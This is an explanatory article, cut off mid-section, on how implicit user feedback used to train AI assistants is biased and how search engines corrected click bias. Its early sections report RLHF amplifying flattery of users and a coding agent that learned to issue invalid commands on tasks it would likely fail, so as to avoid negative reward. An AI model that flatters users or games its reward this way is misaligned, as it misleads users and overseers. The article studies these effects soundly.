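# Biases in user feedback from deployed AI assistants when it is used as preference training data

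## What is implicit user feedback, and how does it become a training signal?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that operate these assistants record how people respond to replies, such as whether they press the thumbs-up button, copy a paragraph, or ask the same question again. Some companies then use these records to train the next version of the model. But people's reactions depend on more than the quality of a reply, and a model trained on them picks up those other influences too. Search engineers had a similar problem in the 2000s, when they began to train rankings on clicks.

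### What a deployed assistant records

Buttons are the most visible source of feedback. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on these hearts. Meta also runs AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For these, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down and written comments, along with behaviour that users don't intend as a rating, such as regenerating a reply or sending another message within ten minutes.

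Implicit feedback also comes from what people do with the text, such as copying an answer into a document or forwarding an itinerary to a friend. In the code editor Cursor, the Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer either accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. Cursor also has a coding agent, Composer, for larger tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues track whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

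Follow-up messages can be specific. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains that they wanted only YES or NO. Other signals are coarser, such as whether the user comes back the next day (Han and colleagues) or switches to a different model (OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*). ChatGPT also occasionally shows two replies to the same question and asks the user to pick one.

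Search engines rely heavily on clicks on links, which are scarce in chat. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, give this as a main reason why implicit feedback has been used less for language models than for search. They used mouse movements and webcam eye-tracking instead, which raised the accuracy of their preference predictions from 55% to 64%.

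Researchers disagree about which of these signals count as "implicit". Han and colleagues apply the term to heart reactions. Chang and colleagues class thumbs as explicit and reserve "implicit" for mouse and gaze. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, count ratings and pairwise choices as explicit, yet list "liking" with copying and sharing. Here, implicit feedback means any evidence of preference that users leave in ordinary use, without being hired to judge. That includes optional thumbs and hearts (together called production ratings). This broad definition suits a study of bias because users choose whether to leave a thumb or copy a response, and that choice causes much of the bias.

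### Why companies want this data

The established alternative to user feedback is to hire annotators, who read pairs of replies and mark the better one according to written guidelines. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that this is expensive and hard to scale, and that annotators may know little about the topics people now bring to assistants. Users know what they meant by their own questions, and there are very many users. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain).

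Han and colleagues also argue that a model tuned to please annotators may miss what the public wants, because annotators follow a standard that researchers wrote, while real users have their own goals and contexts. This is plausible, though they support it more with argument than with measurement.

Feedback is also sparse relative to traffic. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of users give thumbs feedback. Companies also cannot check the feedback. Cai and Li note that a company cannot choose the users' questions or ask users to label the same pair twice, both of which are routine with paid staff. Nie and colleagues had millions of real conversations but still used trained annotators' preferences as their main reward, because the user signals remained noisy after extensive filtering.

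### From reactions to a reward model

Training requires scores for many replies that no user will ever see or react to. Developers therefore usually train a reward model, a second model that takes a conversation *x* and a reply *y* and predicts how good people would find the reply.

One form is a binary classifier. Each logged reply gets the label *s* = 1 if the user reacted and *s* = 0 if not. The model produces a number *u*(*x*, *y*), and the logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns that number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises

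loss = −[*s* log σ(*u*(*x*, *y*)) + (1 − *s*) log(1 − σ(*u*(*x*, *y*)))],

which is small when the model gives high probabilities to the replies that drew a reaction and low ones to the rest.

The other form needs two replies to the same prompt, with a record of which one the judge preferred. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)).

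Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means they look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The loss for each pair is −log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)).

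The subtraction cancels anything that raises the scores of both replies equally, such as a cheerful topic or a generous user. A binary classifier does not cancel these effects. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between kinds of conversation, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict reactions well by recognising the kind of conversation, while learning little about which of two replies to the same message is better.

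Most production feedback, however, is a single reaction to a single reply. Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost without pairs, using a public dataset of paired preferences from the AI company Anthropic. They discarded one reply from each pair at random, labelled the remaining one good or bad, and trained a binary classifier on these labels. It ranked held-out pairs only about 3% less accurately than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. This result is encouraging but limited, because a paid rater had judged every remaining reply in the experiment, while nearly all replies in production receive no judgement.

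### How the score trains the assistant, and why small biases grow

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure for ChatGPT. The model being trained, called the policy, writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The reward can combine several signals, which may include user ratings from the deployed product.

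Some systems skip the reward model and use the user's reaction directly as the reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of Tab's reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the policy does best by showing a suggestion only when *p* exceeds 0.25.

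In either case the policy drifts towards whatever scores well, for good reasons or bad. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for this kind of training.) The usual objective is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution has a simple form:

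π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)).

Here π_base is the original model, π is the trained model, and β is the optimisation pressure, which is high when the penalty is weak. Training multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose that the original model flatters the user in 20% of its replies, and that flattering replies receive half a point more reward than plain ones but are otherwise the same. Under Bradley-Terry, half a point means that people chose the flattering reply in 62% of comparisons, a mild preference. With the same reward model, and therefore the same bias, flattery rises to 29% of replies at β = 1, 65% at β = 4 and 97% at β = 10.

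A simpler method, best-of-*N*, has the same tendency. The model writes *N* replies and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. In the example, the system keeps a flattering reply whenever at least one of the *N* replies contains flattery, which happens 59% of the time with *N* = 4 and 97% with *N* = 16. These rates would be the same however small the reward gap, because the system uses only the ranking of the replies.

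Real rewards vary within each kind of reply, so the outcome is rarely this simple. Shapira and colleagues show that a behaviour becomes more common when it correlates positively with e^(β*r*) among the original model's replies. As β grows, a few flattering replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh many good corrections. The change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the behaviour's original frequency, so flattery increases little in situations where the original model almost never flatters.

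Optimising a policy against a reward model starts to do harm past a certain point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and comparing its score, treated as the true one, with the score being optimised. The true score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also considered the amount of preference data, and found that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that holds beyond the 300,000 comparisons in their largest dataset, going from a million comparisons to a billion would increase the attainable gain by a little over a fifth.

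This weakens the argument for collecting more feedback, and the argument is weaker still when the feedback is biased. The labels in that experiment came from the gold model itself, so adding more brought the learned reward closer to the true one. If users consistently favour flattery, another billion reactions will only give a more precise estimate of that preference.

A model can also exploit missing feedback. Composer's developers at first discarded training examples where the agent issued an invalid command. Training then pushed the agent towards invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

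### Separating approval from the act of reacting

Wang and colleagues, who propose a correction method called ImplicitRM, use a notation that makes the role of silence explicit. *Y*\* is the user's true preference: 1 if the user approves of the reply and 0 if not. *T* is 1 if the user is disposed to act on approval, for example by copying, and 0 if not. The company records only the product,

*Y* = *Y*\* × *T*.

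| Situation | *Y*\* | *T* | Recorded *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the reply and copies it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Likes the reply but has no use for a copy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Would have copied a good reply, but dislikes this one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dislikes the reply and would not have copied it anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four situations look the same in the log. The probability of a recorded reaction is the probability that the user approves multiplied by the probability that an approving user acts. The second probability is a propensity, the probability that a reaction gets recorded regardless of the reply's quality.

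Suppose a user asks for help with a letter to a landlord. The assistant could write a finished draft, which 60% of users would like, or first ask two questions about the lease, which 80% would like. Half of the users who like the draft copy it, but only one in fifty of those who like the questions copy them. The copy rates are then 30% and 1.6%, so a reward model trained on copies will score the draft much higher, even though fewer users liked it.

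The equation is idealised. It assumes that a reaction always means approval, but a user may copy a faulty answer to complain about it. It also describes signals that can only be positive, such as copies and hearts. Where users can also press thumbs down, the log contains some definite negatives, and only the unrated replies remain ambiguous.

### Biased against what?

Feedback is biased if a reward model trained on an unlimited amount of it would still miss its target. Bias in this sense differs from noise, such as the noise careless users add. Cai and Li model these users in comparison mode as choosing the better reply with probability 1/2 + η(*p* − 1/2), where *p* is the share of all people who would prefer it and η, between 0 and 1, measures attention. If *p* is 80% and users are half attentive, they still choose the better reply 65% of the time. This kind of inattention weakens the measured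 preference but doesn't reverse it, so enough data will show which reply more people prefer.

The definition requires a target, and at least three are in use: what the user liked at the time, what the user would endorse later, and what is correct. For example, a user might upload a business forecast that counts one source of income twice and ask whether it looks sound. The user may well enjoy a reply that praises the plan, but a week later, at the bank, would rather have heard about the mistake. The forecast is wrong whether or not anyone notices. A thumbs-up on that reply can accurately record what the user liked and still be misleading about the other two targets.

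Whether a user later endorses their feedback doesn't always match whether the answer was correct, either. A user who never discovers an error will continue to endorse their praise, and a user who requests a poem may regret sending it even though a poem has no correct answer. When choosing reward signals, OpenAI asks separately whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and whether users like them. Here, *Y*\* stands for whether the user liked the answer at the time, since a single reaction can't be expected to reveal more than that.

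Feedback misses these targets in three main ways. First, a reply's position, length, formatting, tone or speed can change how users react even when the substance is the same. Second, only some users react, and only to some replies at some moments, so their reactions are not a random sample. Third, users may reward a reply because it agrees with them or sounds confident when they can't tell whether it is right, so their feedback reflects satisfaction rather than correctness.

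## How did search engines learn to correct clicks for position?

The results at the top of a search page get most of the clicks. A search engine that treats every click as a sign of relevance will therefore tend to keep its current top results at the top. In the 2000s, researchers began to measure how much of a result's click rate comes from its position. They then developed ways to remove this effect, and this work is known as counterfactual (or unbiased) learning to rank.

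### What people look at before they click

A click log records which results a person clicked but not which ones they looked at. *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) used eye-tracking to measure this, and *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) gave a fuller account. The researchers asked 34 Cornell students to use Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and got complete eye-movement data for 29 of them. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more often.

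Google's top result may have been better, or the students may have trusted Google's ordering. To separate these explanations, the researchers recruited 22 more students and routed their searches through a server that could reorder the results. Some students saw Google's normal ranking, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw all the results (usually ten) in reverse order. None suspected any manipulation. Separate judges, who saw the results in random order, ranked the abstracts (the title, snippet and address of each result) by how promising they looked.

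| Ranking shown | More relevant of the top two | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The more relevant abstract won 34 to 2 when it was on top but lost 15 to 9 when it was second, so position affected which one participants chose. Joachims and colleagues called this effect trust bias. The counts are small and the participants were all students, but the difference was statistically significant in both the normal and the swapped condition.

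The students didn't follow the ranking blindly, though. When the results were in reverse order, they clicked further down the page, at an average rank of 4.03 instead of 2.66. The abstracts they clicked were also less relevant, with an average rank in the judges' ordering of 2.45, compared with 2.10 on normal pages. A click therefore depends on the quality of the alternatives as well as on the result itself.

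The researchers concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". A click is weak evidence that a page is relevant in absolute terms, but fairly good evidence that it is more relevant than a page the user saw and passed over. If someone skips result 2 and clicks result 3, they probably saw both, since the students had looked at result 2 before 83% of their clicks on result 3. Preferences inferred from such skips matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time in the first phase, while the judges matched each other 89.5% of the time. Accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. It was somewhat lower, at 78.2%, when judges assessed the pages instead of the abstracts, because an abstract can make a page seem more relevant than it is.

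Other plausible rules did worse. One assumed that a user's later click goes to a better result than their earlier click, but it was right only 29% of the time on reversed pages, though there were few cases. Abandoned searches were more useful. When a student clicked nothing, rewrote the query and then clicked a result, the judges preferred that result to the top two on the abandoned page 84% of the time.

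However, a ranker trained on skips tends to reverse the existing ranking. The rule produces a preference only when a user clicks a result below one they skipped, so every preference goes against the current order. A click on the top result produces no preference. To use all the clicks, engineers needed to estimate how much attention each position gets.

### Two models of attention

The position-based model splits the probability of a click into two factors:

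P(click on *d* at rank *k*) = P(examined at rank *k*) × P(*d* is relevant) = θ_*k* × γ_*d*.

Here θ_*k* is the share of users who examine rank *k*, and γ_*d* is the share of users who would find document *d* relevant. The formula has the same form as the earlier product of approval and the propensity to act on it, with examination as the propensity. The model assumes that examination depends only on rank and that a document is equally relevant wherever it appears.

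The cascade model drops the first of these assumptions. Users read from the top and leave as soon as they find a worthwhile result, so

P(click at rank *k*) = γ_*k* × (1 − γ_1) × (1 − γ_2) × … × (1 − γ_(*k*−1)),

where γ_*k* is the relevance of the document at rank *k*. If the first three results have relevance 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, then 56% of users reach the third result and 34% click it. If a document with relevance 0.9 takes the top place, only 8% reach the third result and about 5% click it, although its rank and its relevance have not changed.

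*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell et al., 2008) tested four explanations of position bias by altering the rankings of a major search engine. The idea that some users click on the first result indiscriminately fitted the clicks poorly, as did the idea that attention just decays down the page. The cascade model fitted best for the top few results.

The eye-tracking data suggest that a strict cascade isn't quite right either. When the students clicked the first result, they had already looked at the second 57% of the time, which would never happen in a strict cascade. Most of the corrections below use the position-based model because it is simple, with one examination rate per rank.

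### Dividing clicks by examination

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, applied a technique from causal inference called inverse propensity scoring (IPS). IPS counts a click 2.5 times if only 40% of users examine the position where it occurred. A pollster can likewise count each answer from a group 2.5 times if only 40% of that group answers the phone.

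Suppose a search engine shows document A at rank 1 and document B at rank 3.

| | A (rank 1) | B (rank 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Users who examine it | 100% | 40% |
| Users who would find it relevant | 30% | 60% |
| Clicks per 1,000 searches | 300 | 240 |
| Weight of each click | 1 | 2.5 |
| Corrected score | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A looks better on raw clicks, with a click rate of 30% against B's 24%. After the correction, B scores twice as high as A, which matches their true relevance.

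This result holds in general. Let *C* be 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. Under the position-based model, the average of *C* is θ_*k*γ_*d*, so the average of *C*/θ_*k* is θ_*k*γ_*d*/θ_*k* = γ_*d*. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many searches, even though each search that shows B contributes either 0 or 2.5 rather than 0.6.

The same weights can score a ranking that no user has ever seen, and this is why the field calls itself counterfactual. One simple measure of a ranking is the sum of the ranks of its relevant documents, where a lower sum is better. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel estimate it from *N* logged searches as

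(1/*N*) × Σ over clicked documents of [rank in the new ranking ÷ θ at the rank where the user clicked].

To see why this works, consider one document in one search. Let *r* be 1 if the user would find the document relevant and 0 otherwise, and let *o* be 1 if the user examined it and 0 otherwise. The document adds *o* × *r* × (new rank)/θ_*k* to the sum. Since *o* equals 1 with probability θ_*k*, the average contribution is *r* × (new rank), which is what a full set of relevance judgements would give. The sum over all documents and searches therefore equals the true measure on average.

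With A first and B third, the corrected estimate is 0.30 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.1. Swapping the two documents lowers it to 0.30 × 3 + 0.60 × 1 = 1.5, so the engine should move B up. With raw clicks, the estimate would be 1.02 for the current order and 1.14 for the swapped order, so the engine would leave A on top.

The sum includes only clicked documents, so it doesn't matter whether a missing click means that the user disliked a document or never saw it. Unlike earlier methods, which estimated the relevance of each document separately, this method also doesn't require the same query to occur many times. A learning algorithm can treat every click as one training example and multiply the penalty for ranking that document too low by 1/θ_*k*. The penalty for a mistake on a document that a user clicked at rank 3 is then 2.5 times the penalty for the same mistake on one clicked at rank 1.

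The researchers tested this on a Yahoo dataset of queries with human relevance ratings. They simulated users who examined the result at rank *k* with probability 1/*k* and made about a third of their clicks on irrelevant documents. As the number of clicks grew, the corrected ranker approached the quality of one trained on the full human ratings. The uncorrected ranker barely improved, because more clicks don't remove the position bias.

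The guarantee requires a correct click model, known examination rates, and some chance of examination at every rank (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020, *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*). The simulation met all three conditions by design.

### Estimating how many users examine each rank

Real logs do not record which results users examined. Engineers need only the relative examination rates between positions, such as θ_3/θ_1, because multiplying all the rates by the same constant doesn't change which ranking scores best.

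The most direct method is to swap results at random. For a small share of searches, the engine exchanges the result at rank 1 with the one at rank *k*, and records how often users click the formerly top result in its new place. Chance alone decides which results move, so the moved results are as relevant on average as those that stay. Any fall in their click rate must come from examination, if the position-based model holds:

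θ_*k*/θ_1 = (click rate of top results moved to rank *k*) ÷ (click rate of top results left at rank 1).

If top results get clicks in 30% of searches when they stay at rank 1 and 12% when they are moved to rank 3, then the ratio θ_3/θ_1 is 0.4. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel ran swaps of this kind for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, covering the first 21 ranks. After smoothing, the lowest ratio to θ_1 was about 0.12.

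Swaps give some users worse results, especially when the best result moves far down the page. An engine can limit this by swapping only neighbouring results and multiplying the ratios, so that θ_3/θ_1 = (θ_2/θ_1) × (θ_3/θ_2), but the errors in the ratios then accumulate down the list.

Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, noticed that search companies already move results around whenever they test a new ranker. Their method, intervention harvesting, uses query-document pairs for which one ranker would put the document at rank *k* and another would put it at rank *k*′. If the company assigns searches to rankers at random, it also randomizes which of the two positions the document appears in, as in a swap experiment.

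The method adjusts for rankers that handle different numbers of searches. Suppose the old ranker handles 75% of searches and puts a group of documents at rank 1, while the new one handles 25% and puts the same documents at rank 3. If the documents get 900 clicks under the old ranker and 120 under the new one, dividing by the shares of traffic gives 1,200 and 480, and θ_3/θ_1 is again 0.4. No query has to occur twice, because the calculation uses only the rank each ranker would have given the document. But both rankers must receive the same mix of queries. An A/B test ensures this by assigning searches to rankers at random. If the logs come from successive versions of a ranker, the mix may differ because users and their questions may have changed in between.

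The researchers also developed an estimator, AllPairs, that fits the examination rates to the data from every pair of ranks at once. In simulations, chaining neighbouring ranks needed at least ten times as much data to reach the same accuracy. They then compared AllPairs with real swap experiments in two search engines. On the full-text search of the preprint server arXiv, with about 53,000 queries split between the two methods, the estimates mostly agreed, and AllPairs had narrower margins of error. On Google Drive, two rankers gave identical top-five lists for 75% of queries, so there was much less usable data per query, but the AllPairs estimates were still close to the swap results.

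This is good evidence that harvesting can replace swaps, but weaker evidence that the examination rates are right, because both methods assume the position-based model. If attention depends on the quality of the results above, as in a cascade model, both will produce an average that fits few individual searches. Harvesting makes it easy to estimate separate rates for different kinds of query, such as searches for a particular website and searches for information.

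A third method, which Xuanhui Wang and colleagues at Google published in 2018, does not require moving any results. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between guessing the hidden facts and re-estimating the rates from those guesses. In the example, B gets no click in 76 of every 100 searches. In 16 of these the user examined B and found it irrelevant, in 36 the user would have liked B but never looked, and in 24 the user never looked and would not have liked it. The expectation step calculates these proportions from the current estimates of θ and γ. When B gets no click, the chance that the user looked at it is therefore 16/76, or 21%.

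The maximisation step uses these chances to update the examination rate of each rank. It also trains a regression model to predict relevance from features of the query and the document, so the method can learn from queries that occur only once. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

The weak point of EM is its regression model. If a ranker always puts the best documents first, attention and relevance both decrease down the page, and EM relies on the regression to separate their effects on click rates. Agarwal and colleagues point out that building an accurate model of relevance is as hard as the ranking problem, and that errors in the model distort the examination rates. On Google Drive, the EM estimates differed substantially from the swap results, though they were closer to them than raw click rates were.

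### Correcting for trust in the ranking

Dividing clicks by the probability that users examined a result corrects only for clicks that are missing because users didn't look. The eye-tracking studies had also found that top results got extra clicks from people who looked at both abstracts and chose the worse one.

Mistaken clicks do little harm if they are equally common at every rank. Suppose users who examine a relevant result click it with probability ε⁺, and those who examine an irrelevant one click it with probability ε⁻. The corrected score then averages (ε⁺ − ε⁻)γ_*d* + ε⁻. This average rises with true relevance in the same way at every rank, so the documents stay in the right order even though their scores don't equal their true relevance.

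With trust bias, ε⁻ is higher near the top. Vardasbi and colleagues write the click probability as

P(click on *d* at rank *k*) = θ_*k* × [ε⁺_*k* γ_*d* + ε⁻_*k* (1 − γ_*d*)] = α_*k* γ_*d* + β_*k*,

where α_*k* = θ_*k*(ε⁺_*k* − ε⁻_*k*) and β_*k* = θ_*k* ε⁻_*k*. The first term is the part of the click rate that responds to relevance. The second, β_*k*, is the click rate that a completely irrelevant document would get at that rank. Dividing can undo a multiplication but not an addition, so the authors subtract first:

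corrected click = (*C* − β_*k*)/α_*k*.

Its average is (α_*k*γ_*d* + β_*k* − β_*k*)/α_*k* = γ_*d*. They call this an affine correction, after the mathematical term for multiplying by one constant and adding another. If β_*k* is zero at every rank, the correction reduces to IPS.

The paper's simulations include a setting with high trust bias, in which users who examine rank 1 click 98% of relevant documents and 65% of irrelevant ones. At rank 3, they click 96% of relevant documents and about 22% of irrelevant ones. The example below applies these click rates to documents A and B, with the same examination rates and relevance as before.

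| | A (rank 1, relevance 0.3) | B (rank 3, relevance 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 74.9% | 26.6% |
| IPS score | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| α_*k* | 0.33 | 0.296 |
| β_*k* | 0.65 | 0.088 |
| Affine score | 0.30 | 0.60 |

IPS now puts A first, but the affine correction restores the right order by subtracting from a document's total when it isn't clicked. When A appears at rank 1, a click adds 1.06 to its total and a missing click subtracts 1.97. The penalty is large because documents at rank 1 get so many undeserved clicks that a missing click there is strong evidence against a document. At rank 3, a click adds 3.08 and a missing click subtracts only 0.30.

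The authors prove that, in general, no choice of weights can fix IPS. A fair correction has to give equal scores to two equally relevant documents at different ranks. In the example, a completely irrelevant document gets 7.4 times as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 3, so a click at rank 3 would have to count 7.4 times as much. But a document that everyone finds relevant gets only 2.6 times as many clicks at rank 1. No single weight is right for both documents, and choosing between weights would require already knowing how relevant each document is. The exception is when ε⁺ and ε⁻ change between ranks in exactly the same proportion, which the authors consider too unlikely to matter in practice.

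The proof also covers Bayes-IPS, an earlier method that engineers designed for trust bias. It multiplies each IPS-weighted click by ε⁺_*k*/(ε⁺_*k* + ε⁻_*k*), which reduces the value of clicks at ranks where many are mistaken. In the example, it gives A 0.45 and B 0.54, so it ranks them correctly but understates the gap. If B's relevance were 0.4 instead of 0.6, B would score 0.42, and Bayes-IPS would wrongly rank it below A.

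To use the affine correction, an engineer must estimate, for each rank, the probability of a click on a relevant document and on an irrelevant one. The paper estimates these with a version of EM, so its method also needs a good relevance model. Its experiments used human relevance ratings and up to eight million simulated clicks, with simulated users who followed the same trust-bias formula that the method corrects. The experiments therefore confirm that the correction works when users follow the formula, but they cannot show how closely real users do.

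*Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) treats the observed click rates as a mixture of two groups, one from relevant documents and one from irrelevant ones. Its proof that the method is unbiased does not require accurate estimates of the bias parameters. In the paper's tests, the method matched or beat the affine correction and trained far faster.

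### Results below the cut-off

Most search pages show a limited number of results. If a page shows five, users never see the document that the ranker puts sixth, so its examination rate is zero and it gets no clicks. IPS then has no clicks to reweight, and more logging won't show whether users would have liked that document.

Oosterhuis and de Rijke addressed this in 2020 with a policy-aware correction. It requires a logging policy (the ranker that was running when the clicks were recorded) with some randomness in it, so that a document sometimes makes the cut. The propensity of a document is then its average chance of examination over all the places where the policy might have put it:

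ρ_*d* = Σ_*k* P(policy puts *d* at rank *k*) × θ_*k*.

Suppose the policy moves the sixth document up to rank 5 in one search out of ten, and 20% of users examine rank 5. Then ρ_*d* = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so each click counts 50 times. Averaged over all searches, including those in which the document did not appear, clicks occur at a rate of ρ_*d*γ_*d*, so dividing by ρ_*d* gives γ_*d*, as before.

The policy-aware correction can't help a document that the policy never shows. Vardasbi and colleagues note that it also has the same problem with trust bias as ordinary IPS, because it only reweights clicks.

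### Rare clicks and large weights

A correction can be right on average and still be useless on the data at hand. If half of all users would find the sixth document relevant, its true relevance is 0.5. If it gets an average of one click per 100 searches, the correction counts each click 50 times. After 100 searches, there is a 37% chance that the document has no clicks, which makes its estimated relevance 0, and a 26% chance that it has two or more, which makes the estimate 1 or higher.

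The standard remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity τ and raises any smaller value to it. With τ = 0.1, each click on the sixth document counts 10 times instead of 50. The estimate fluctuates much less, but it now averages 0.1 instead of 0.5. For a single search, clipping cuts the variance from 24.75 to 0.99 and introduces an error of 0.4 that no amount of data removes. The expected squared errors after *n* searches are

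unclipped: 24.75/*n*

clipped: 0.16 + 0.99/*n*.

Clipping gives a better estimate up to about 150 searches, after which the unclipped estimate is better. The best clipping threshold therefore depends on the amount of data, and engineers usually choose it by testing on held-out clicks.

The simulations of Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel showed the same pattern. On small datasets, the uncorrected ranker beat the one corrected with unclipped IPS, and clipping improved the corrected ranker. The researchers also deliberately gave the algorithm wrong examination rates. Overestimating the small rates did little damage, but underestimating them could do a lot because it gave a few clicks huge weights. When engineers are unsure how many people look at the bottom of a page, it is safer to guess high.

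Doubly robust estimation, which Oosterhuis adapted to position bias in 2023, reduces the damage that clipping does. It starts from a model's prediction *m* of the document's relevance and uses clicks only to correct that prediction. In simplified form, leaving out trust bias, the estimate from one search is

*m* + (*C* − θ_*k* *m*)/ρ,

where ρ is the clipped propensity and θ_*k* is zero if the document did not appear. The term θ_*k* *m* is the click rate that the prediction implies. If users click more often than that, the estimate rises above *m*, and if they click less often, it falls below.

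For the sixth document, with a true relevance of 0.5 and a clipped propensity of 0.1, the estimate averages 0.1 + 0.8*m*, where *m* is the predicted relevance. A perfect prediction of 0.5 gives 0.5. A prediction of 0.4 gives 0.42, which is much closer to the truth than the 0.1 from clipped IPS, and the variance stays low. A poor prediction of 0.9 gives 0.82, because the estimate depends mostly on the prediction when clicks are few. For a document that never appears, the estimate is the prediction.

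The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is unbiased if either the relevance prediction is correct, or the propensity is correct and needs no clipping. In other fields, researchers using doubly robust methods usually know who received the treatment, for example which patients took a drug. Here the treatment is examination, which click logs don't record, so Oosterhuis replaced it with the average examination rate at each rank. Both conditions therefore depend on correct examination rates. If the rates are wrong, the estimate is biased even with a perfect relevance prediction, because the formula compares the clicks with the wrong expected rate.

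## Did the corrections work on real search logs?

The corrections worked well in simulations, where the simulated users often behaved exactly as the corrections assumed. With real users, several companies report gains in their own products, but the largest public test found almost none.

### Gains reported by companies

Google tried the corrections early in personal search, where people look through their own email or stored files. Outside raters can't judge these results because the documents are private, so Google depends on clicks. The usual training method compares clicked results with unclicked ones, so it can't use searches without a click. Searches whose relevant document was far down the list are therefore under-represented in the training data. *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search* (2016) describes a correction that gives these searches more weight. In experiments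 with live users, it significantly improved search results.

Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) found in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search* that bias estimates from the EM method described above also improved rankers significantly. They also measured how much random reordering harms users' search results, using the reciprocal rank of the clicked result, which is 1 for a click on the top result, 1/2 for a click on the second, and so on. Shuffling the top three email results lowered the average by 13.9%, and shuffling the top five file results lowered it by 31.0%. Swapping only the first two results lowered it by 6.8% in email and 12.4% in file search, while swaps further down had no significant effect.

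Google later tested a broader version of the correction on three recommender systems in Google Drive, including with live users, and again reported significant improvements. An eBay study, *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (Aslanyan and Porwal, 2018), found that a search model trained with its bias estimates beat both an uncorrected model and one corrected with EM. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, 2025) reports that its method, which doesn't estimate examination rates, beat other corrections on industrial data.

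These results are encouraging, but they come mostly from private data that outsiders can't re-analyse. In personal search, Google also has to judge success by what users do, since nobody else can rate the documents. An expert might see no improvement in a ranker that scores higher on that measure.

### A public test on Baidu

In 2022, researchers released Baidu-ULTR, a dataset of over 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu, with expert ratings for about 7,000 queries. In their tests, four well-known corrections did no better overall than a "naive" model, which treats clicked results as relevant and unclicked results as irrelevant.

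Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected that flaws in the experiment had caused this result. A random ordering of the test documents scored higher than any of the original models. The original IPS model had used position-bias estimates from a software library instead of ones from Baidu's clicks. More than 20% of the documents were placeholders, such as a box listing what other people searched for. Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and trained new models, most of them on about 1.8 million sessions. They tested these models on 6,985 queries for which experts had graded each document from 0 to 4.

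Their main measure was DCG@10 (discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a ranker for putting highly graded documents near the top. The usual formula is

DCG@10 = Σ over ranks *k* = 1 to 10 of (2^(grade at rank *k*) − 1)/log₂(*k* + 1).

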